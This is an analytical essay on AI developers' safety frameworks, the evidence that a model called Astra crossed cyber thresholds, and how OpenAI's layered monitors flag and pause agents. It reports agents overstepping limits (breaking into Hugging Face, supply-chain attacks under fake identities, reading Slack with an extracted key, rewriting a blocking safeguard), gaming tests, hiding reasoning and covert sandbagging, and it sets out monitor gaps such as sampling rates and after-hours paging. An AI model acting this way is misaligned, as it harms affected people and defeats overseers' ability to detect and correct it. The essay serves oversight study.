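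Google's framework does not require it to halt development merely because a model has become too capable. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google must reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before external release, but the framework expressly exempts internal use and further development. For AI research and stealth, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Security is a condition for continuing development, which could in theory force a stop. However, Google can meet this condition by judging its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

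Google's firm commitment is therefore to delay deployment. It releases a model at one of these levels externally only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't say who makes up this function. Its members may consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker protection, so the limit depends partly on how much risk the release would add. A small release to trusted testers may go ahead without the usual full assessment if the same function accepts the risk. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities.

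### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy made the strongest promise to stop. It defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this promise, summarising it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In that version, a model would reach the threshold most relevant to agents if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

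Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 on 24 February and made a series of smaller revisions, up to version 3.4 on 8 July. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own commitments. These are largely a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which are subject to rules on publication and external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

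MarketNews' summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons: capability thresholds had turned out blurrier than Anthropic expected, government regulation was moving slowly, and a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels.

Blurry thresholds are a problem for every framework in this section. If tests can't show that a model is either dangerous or safe, a company with a strict pledge must either stop on weak evidence or talk itself into a favourable reading of the results. Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause and stated how it would treat unclear results, much as OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

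The competition argument is better. As with the case for marginal limits, a careful company that stops alone may leave the public no safer. Whether this justifies dropping the pledge depends on how others respond to a pause. Competitors might ignore it, but they might also match it, or a government might take it as evidence that the danger is serious. A company is more likely to prompt one of those last two responses if it promises to stop regardless of what competitors do than if it promises to stop when it would lose little by doing so.

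Under the new condition, the commitment to pause no longer applies in a close race, when waiting is hardest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also has to estimate its own lead, partly from what it can learn about competitors' unreleased models.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Zhu's count of weakened commitments, described earlier, suggests a wider pattern. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thinks they are appropriate.

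Anthropic notes in its log of updates that this was already true of version 3.0. It is also true of every other company, and knowing that a company is free to stop doesn't let outsiders predict when it will.

In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market flotation. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's chief executive now puts more weight on the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it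 back. If competition makes a voluntary pause unworkable, the natural remedy is a legal requirement that binds every competitor.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Three other large developers published frameworks in early 2025 that cover much of the same ground. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and it couldn't mitigate the risk. That version had no threshold for autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its name with OpenAI's compliance document, tracked advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks independently, including AI research. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't sufficiently mitigate a risk. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) set a threshold at the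 full automation of AI research, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model above it without appropriate safeguards.

xAI went further than the others in publishing numbers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and gives dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2 on a test called MASK.

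Both limits improve on "sufficiently minimize" because an outsider could check them. But the limit on restricted queries is less strict than it appears. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 versions would get an answer about 64% of the time. The rate also gives equal weight to a vague answer and a working recipe. It applies to questions that testers recognised as dangerous, whereas someone using an agent can split an attack into steps that each look like ordinary programming.

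MASK records what a model states as true under neutral conditions, then pressures it to say something else. The model lies if it contradicts its earlier statement, so an honest mistake doesn't count. A model could lie in 49% of these situations and still pass. Even a much stricter limit would reveal little about an agent's conduct, because MASK tests statements and an agent can do harm without making any, for example by deleting a log that nobody asks about.

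### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

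Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on risk, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of. METR's finding that eight of the twelve had conditions for halting development is compatible with this, because a promise to pause if a risk can't be sufficiently mitigated counts as a condition for halting even though it doesn't specify which capability would trigger the pause.

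The scores are based on companies' documents, so a company gets credit for a written procedure it may not follow and none for a good practice it keeps private. The criteria come from industries with decades of failure data, so a low mark for missing risk estimates partly reflects the limits of the science. The study also predates Google's version 3.1 and Anthropic's version 3.0. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because Meta and OpenAI had each written one.

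Developers have an argument for keeping safeguard requirements loose. Google says it can't always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a capability level. OpenAI presents its list of safeguards as examples and says that many of the techniques need more research. A 2023 rule requiring a particular filter could easily have locked companies into a method that no longer worked by 2026. Google adds that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, so it recommends security levels for all developers.

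There is a good argument for leaving the choice of safeguards open, but a company can still decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, what happens when the evidence is unclear, and who outside the management team must agree. Google's safety cases and Anthropic's external reviews are steps toward this. In OpenAI's framework, though, the same executives can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, accept the remaining risk and approve the release.

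## What evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold?

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, announced that the company could not rule out that capability. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company published much of the evidence for this decision, and most of that evidence requires some interpretation.

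### The evidence on Astra

Astra's ExploitBench score is the most striking result but also some of the weakest evidence. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, so the score is little evidence of reliability. The flaws were also public, and Astra may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from memory, and used that to break in.

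Because of this contamination, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. This is better evidence because the Critical definition is about unknown flaws, but it covers only one kind of software.

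OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. The experts could supervise for safety but couldn't offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

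Tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had two successes in its own laboratory and Irregular had none. Two is not "many", so on a strict reading the published evidence probably falls a little short. OpenAI still called the model Critical, and overrating a model's risk is safer than underrating it.

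The other way to meet the definition is to carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal, and stronger evidence for this came three months after the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with modern defences and no deliberate way in. AISI gave the models only an objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

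AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that one important Windows protection was disabled. A router error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. That warning seems right, but the result does show that a model can plan and finish a long attack without help when nobody is trying to stop it, which is roughly what the second half of OpenAI's definition requires.

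### Ruling out and ruling in

Evidence can fall well short of showing either that a model has a capability (ruling it in) or that the model lacks it (ruling it out). OpenAI was in this position on 7 August.

Showing that a model has a capability takes few tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the Zero Energy network were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so 12 successes in 12 runs already establish a high success rate on that network.

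Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold is much harder than showing that it has, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as running out of time or lacking a useful tool. AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability.

The way a developer counts refusals can also decide the result. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is the right one for ruling out a dangerous capability, because someone who gets around the refusals may get correct answers.

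How much evidence should trigger action depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that precautions cost a developer 50 million dollars in delay, and that releasing a Critical model without them would cause an expected 5 billion dollars of harm. Precautions are then worth taking whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1% (50 million divided by 5 billion). A developer who waited until it was 95% sure could accept almost 4.75 billion dollars of expected harm to avoid a 50 million dollar delay. These figures are invented, but waiting for proof would make sense only if the harm were much smaller or the precautions much more expensive.

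A company that acts on every unresolved doubt, however, may end up classing all its models as dangerous, which would make the classification uninformative. As models improve, tests become easier for them, and a test that every new model passes can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's biology results already show signs of this problem. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the model crossed three of four warning lines, but it suspects that two of those tests have become too easy and says laboratory studies may eventually change the conclusion.

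This objection is a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Isolation and monitoring are fairly easy to add and undo, so a developer should add them as soon as it can't rule out a capability. An indefinite halt is far more disruptive and can reasonably wait for better evidence, provided the developer has a plan and a date for getting it. OpenAI's August response roughly followed this approach.

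### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's framework was less flexible because it required the company to halt development at the Critical level until safeguards had been specified. Whether the company complied depends on when that rule began to apply.

If the halt requirement began with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI complied without halting, because it had already described the safeguards it thought necessary and put many of them in place.

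If it began on 7 August, the case is worse, because OpenAI's own practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, so it should have stopped developing Astra. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It later wrote that it held back some larger training runs for future versions while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, and that it restarted the largest on 28 August. Smaller runs had continued under stricter controls. So for part of August, OpenAI was developing Astra-class models while it was still writing at least some of the standard.

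OpenAI could reply that each kind of work had its own standard and was halted until it met that standard. That is sensible engineering, but the framework includes no such provision. On the stricter reading, OpenAI probably broke the letter of its rule but respected much of its purpose, because it slowed down before it was sure. Neither the August nor the September announcement mentions the halt rule. If OpenAI wants credit for following the rule, it should at least explain how it did so.

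OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm along two routes. The first is criminal use of the model, where the evidence for the safeguards is fairly good. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters catch some of what gets through. The combined effect is large. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the looser settings for vetted defenders. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the filters' rules, did find new jailbreaks, and the company says it added protections against them.

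The other route is the model itself doing damage that nobody asked for. To guard against this, OpenAI relied on better alignment, with a live monitor as a second layer. In July, during an internal test, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI said the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the break-in.

Most of these figures compare Astra with Sol, and they are good evidence that Astra was better protected. But Astra is much more capable, and a model that gets past its safeguards half as often can still be more dangerous if each failure does ten times the damage. The comparison doesn't show how much risk remains or how much would have been too much. OpenAI's leadership made those judgments on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, with an internal report that contains details left out of the public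 version.

### What a model tends to do

The case for release therefore relied heavily on how Astra behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. A propensity evaluation tests this by giving a model that chance and recording what it does.

OpenAI built an evaluation from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the test its agents had been attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. It hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. Breaking into that infrastructure took real effort, but much less than solving the problem. With its production safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 56% of runs (55.4% in the system card's slightly later figure). Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and so nearly always had something to gain by cheating.

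In AISI's test, a model works on a difficult security exercise where earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the whole environment, so no real systems are at risk. One way to cheat is a supply-chain attack, which hides harmful code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

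How can Astra be both better and worse behaved than Sol? Part of the answer may be skill, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

In an invented example, Sol tries in 42% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those tries, so it succeeds in 6.3% of all runs. Astra tries in 32% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those tries, so it succeeds in about 29% of all runs despite trying less often. Skill is unlikely to explain all of the actual difference between the models, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than Sol did.

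The two tests also differ in how closely they resemble what Astra had learned to avoid. Its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, though OpenAI says it did not train the model on baited problems of this kind. Attacking the machinery around a test is a fairly obvious form of cheating. Befriending an open-source developer under a false name is a less obvious one, so Astra may not have applied what it had learned.

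It can also be unclear what the model was allowed to do. The system card gives earlier figures from AISI's work, presumably from a different version of the scenario. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Clearer instructions would evidently prevent most of these attacks, but deployers often write unclear ones, and 2 attacks in 500 runs is still a high rate for an agent that runs millions of times.

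The hardest explanation to assess is that Astra may have realised that AISI's world was fake. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI gives a good reason not to rely on this explanation. In earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then exceeded their permitted limits. AISI also reported that in its own testing in July, agents took actions beyond their permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs.

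Astra could also have scored better on OpenAI's bait task because it suspected a test. OpenAI found a good deal of reasoning in those runs about how the model would be graded, much of it about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects a trap has a reason to behave well, even if it would misbehave elsewhere.

A third, less dramatic kind of evidence comes from ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model carry out the next step in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra had been asked to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another,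 it rewrote a safeguard that was blocking a deployment.

There is no single number for how likely Astra is to misbehave. A developer deciding whether to release an agent should give most weight to its worst credible result, because the agent will meet far more situations than testers can invent, including the bad ones. By that standard, OpenAI's clean result with the bait doesn't outweigh AISI's worse one. AISI says its method depends on knowing about past incidents, and that finding new kinds of failure in advance is an urgent unsolved problem.

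### Where the tests run out

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published the result. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

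A test is saturated when a model passes it every time. A saturated test can still show that the model has a capability, but it can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test or rule out that the model has reached the next level. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to assess High cyber capability for this reason. METR has a similar problem measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's current tasks give reliable values only up to about 16 hours, so a threshold for agents that work unsupervised for a week would be well above what it can now measure.

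Models get some high scores by cheating. AISI reports cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In a biology test at OpenAI, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some interim versions worked out that there was exactly one because a setting in the test's software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired the test. Cheating of this kind complicates threshold decisions because it inflates the score but also shows that the model is good at finding loopholes, which a tester would want to know.

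Low misbehaviour scores may also be misleading if the model knows it is being watched. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check helps, but it catches only awareness that the model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

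Apollo Research, a group outside OpenAI that tests models for deception, found even higher awareness, in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. In one of its scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence either way, although such a drop would normally be a large improvement.

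A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which saw the whole exchange, caught almost none from either model. If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

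Astra sandbagged because OpenAI asked it to, and OpenAI doesn't report it doing so unprompted. The finding still weakens some of OpenAI's other conclusions, because they assume that the model was trying. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in biology because Astra fell short on all four tests it now uses for that level, three of which are new. On one of the new tests, predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a warning line of 0.60. (OpenAI calls the lines preliminary, and consulted 14 outside experts in drawing those for the new tests.) It also ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, partly because Astra scored 78% on a set of real research bugs, which was below the warning line for that test. The cyber designation doesn't depend on the same assumption, because a model can't break into a hardened browser by accident.

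### Who checks the evidence?

Because this evidence is so open to interpretation, someone has to set out the reasoning so that others can challenge it. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, which Google's framework requires at its critical levels. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat safety cases as arguments about deployment "in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions about development and internal use as well. Those decisions matter for agents because a developer's own systems are among the first places agents work.

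The simplest safety case is that the model can't do the harm, so it needs no special protection. AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks in November 2024. Less than two years later, the developer of a model like Astra can no longer make it. The developer has to argue that the model won't do the harm or that something will stop it, and both claims depend on the weaker kinds of evidence described above.

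OpenAI now writes safety cases for models in training and internal use, and it has begun to let outsiders examine the evidence. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations to place assessors inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo will have six people working there for four months.

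Apollo will assess four claims that together resemble the outline of a safety case: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because an undetectable attempt wouldn't appear in the record of internal use. OpenAI's own findings on sandbagging and hidden reasoning already cast doubt on the fourth. It is a good sign that OpenAI has asked an outsider to examine that claim in particular.

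In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match a promise by Anthropic to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack newsletter thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors and its choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall well short of the pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. Transluce has six weeks at first and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz also considers Goodfire's role close to contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

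Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired criticised the terms more harshly, saying the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what an outside assessor needs, but they also have reason to be angry with OpenAI.

One complaint is about what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Readers would at least learn that something is missing, though they might still have to guess whether it was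 a trade secret or a failed test.

The more serious problem is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor with that task could have asked in August which standard each Astra training run had to meet, and whether anyone had written that standard down before the run continued.

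## What makes a monitor stop a running agent?

Developers use the tests in the previous section to assess a model before the agent does most of its work. Stopping an agent that is already running requires different systems, and OpenAI has published more about its own than any other developer. Most of the detail comes from posts dated August to November 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that its misbehaviour monitors did not cover.

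### From internal activity to an alert

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitoring in two stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or part of a word. When they detect something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators, which use much more computing and examine tool actions, the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

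OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The most important part of this rule is that waiting for more evidence must be justified when nobody is sure. An engineer with an ambiguous log and an expensive training run would otherwise be tempted to wait. The rule applies to a single session the same logic that OpenAI applied to Astra in August, when it took precautions because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability.

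By 29 October OpenAI had expanded the system to four layers, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Each layer costs more to run than the one before and handles fewer cases.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes (the small classifiers) | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
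| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's available history, with code it can run in isolation to check evidence |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much misconduct as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. Because the probes may still miss unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they classify as harmless. Activity from the most advanced training runs and from the staff's own use of Codex bypasses the probes and goes to the reviewing model, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the delay before the first review.

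At layer 2, a security investigator looks for cases that need someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping its isolated environment. A separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying that may pose no immediate danger. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks how often monitors flag a model as training proceeds, and uses the trend in deciding whether to continue or change the run. A rising number of small offences could therefore cause concern even if none of them justified paging someone.

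### How long does a stop take?

Under the August targets, an alert may take 30 minutes and the decision another 30. If the reviewing model checks only every half hour, an agent that misbehaves just after a check can run for up to 30 minutes more, or about an hour and a half in total. The response may be faster in practice, since NDTV Profit reports that high-priority pages typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert.

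A 90-minute response is fast enough to interrupt a long attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run through AISI's simulated company network took 42.6 hours, but its successor reportedly needed only about five. That raises the response time from less than 4% of the attack's length to about 30%, so a response time that seems adequate this year may be too slow next year.

It is much too slow for an action that takes seconds, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. To prevent those, a developer has to check the action before the tool runs, but OpenAI's internal monitoring mostly works alongside the agent without delaying it. One reason is that training doesn't have to wait for every investigation. The other is that OpenAI has seen models learn to conceal misconduct when training penalised them for revealing it, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample.

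How quickly an alert reaches a person also depends on the time of day. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other monitored work reach people during business hours, so one raised at 7 p.m. on Friday could wait 62 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which makes the 30-minute limits almost irrelevant. OpenAI has also switched off paging for its staff's use of Codex. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. At the end of October, OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity whenever nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard works, the August rule depends heavily on staff being at work.

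OpenAI's reason for limiting the pages is the number of false alarms, and simple arithmetic shows why there are so many.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. A very good detector might catch 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless ones, but it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day for one true one. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each alarm, the developer needs 500 hours of staff time a day, or more than sixty full-time engineers. On most days, each of them would see only false alarms, and they would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

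A second stage that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 10 false alarms a day, which would take five hours to investigate. The chance that an alert is real would rise from about 0.1% to about 9%.

The second stage also wrongly dismisses some real cases. Together the two stages catch 99% × 95%, or about 94%, of dangerous sessions, so they miss about 22 a year. The first stage misses four of those, and the second dismisses the other 18.

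A developer who wants to miss fewer can loosen either stage, and the prices are very different:

- **Loosening the first stage.** If it catches 99.9% of dangerous sessions but flags 1% of harmless ones, staff receive about 100 false alarms a day. The system catches about three more dangerous sessions a year, at a cost of roughly 10,500 extra investigations for each.
- **Loosening the second stage.** If it keeps 99% of true alarms and 2% of false ones, staff receive about 20 false alarms a day. The system catches about 14 more dangerous sessions a year, at roughly 250 extra investigations for each.

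If each investigation costs 100 dollars, the first change costs about a million dollars per additional dangerous session caught, and the second about 25,000. Both are worth the money if a missed session might lead to a billion dollars of damage, but neither is if the worst likely result is a deleted folder. A developer therefore can't choose sensible settings for a monitor without a rough estimate of the harm it is meant to prevent.

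Pausing flagged sessions also interrupts harmless work, and how much it interrupts depends on when the pause comes. A developer could pause all 1,000 flagged sessions immediately and have the second stage clear them automatically. If that took three minutes each, the agents would lose 50 hours of running time a day, a trivial amount across a million sessions, and the dangerous one would stop within minutes. Waiting for the second stage before pausing anything would spare almost all the harmless sessions but let the dangerous one continue during the review. For ordinary use, brief automatic pauses seem better. Training is harder to interrupt because many sessions feed into one process, and a few paused ones can hold up the rest.

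A trigger for alerting people has to sort cases by severity as well as by whether the agent did anything wrong. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million sessions a day would contain about 600 cases of misconduct, and the same two stages would produce about 590 true alarms and 10 false ones. A single catastrophic session would be hard to find among hundreds in which an agent had only read a file without asking. When a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The need to sort by severity is a good argument for OpenAI's separate security investigator.

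Few real figures are available to compare with this example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) covers five months of monitoring of OpenAI's internal coding agents, up to March. In tens of millions of sessions, the system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, close to the 10 in the example, and many came from deliberate tests. The load is manageable, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many real cases the system missed. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents are behaving well or that the detector is set too leniently.

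### Coverage and cost

A monitor can stop an agent only if it covers that agent's run. Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. The August rules extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they covered all use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November monitoring covered most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

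A monitor can cover less traffic than it is meant to. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, tested the older system for three weeks in July and August. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. A gap of that size matters more than most improvements to a detector. In the example above, leaving out 10% of sessions at random would miss about an additional 34 dangerous sessions a year, more than both stages miss together.

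Random sampling catches few of the dangerous sessions that probes miss when such sessions are rare. In the same example, the probes miss about four dangerous sessions a year, and a 5% sample of the traffic they pass would include one of those roughly every five and a half years. Sampling is still useful for finding a common kind of misconduct that the probes don't detect, because a few examples are enough to show the pattern.

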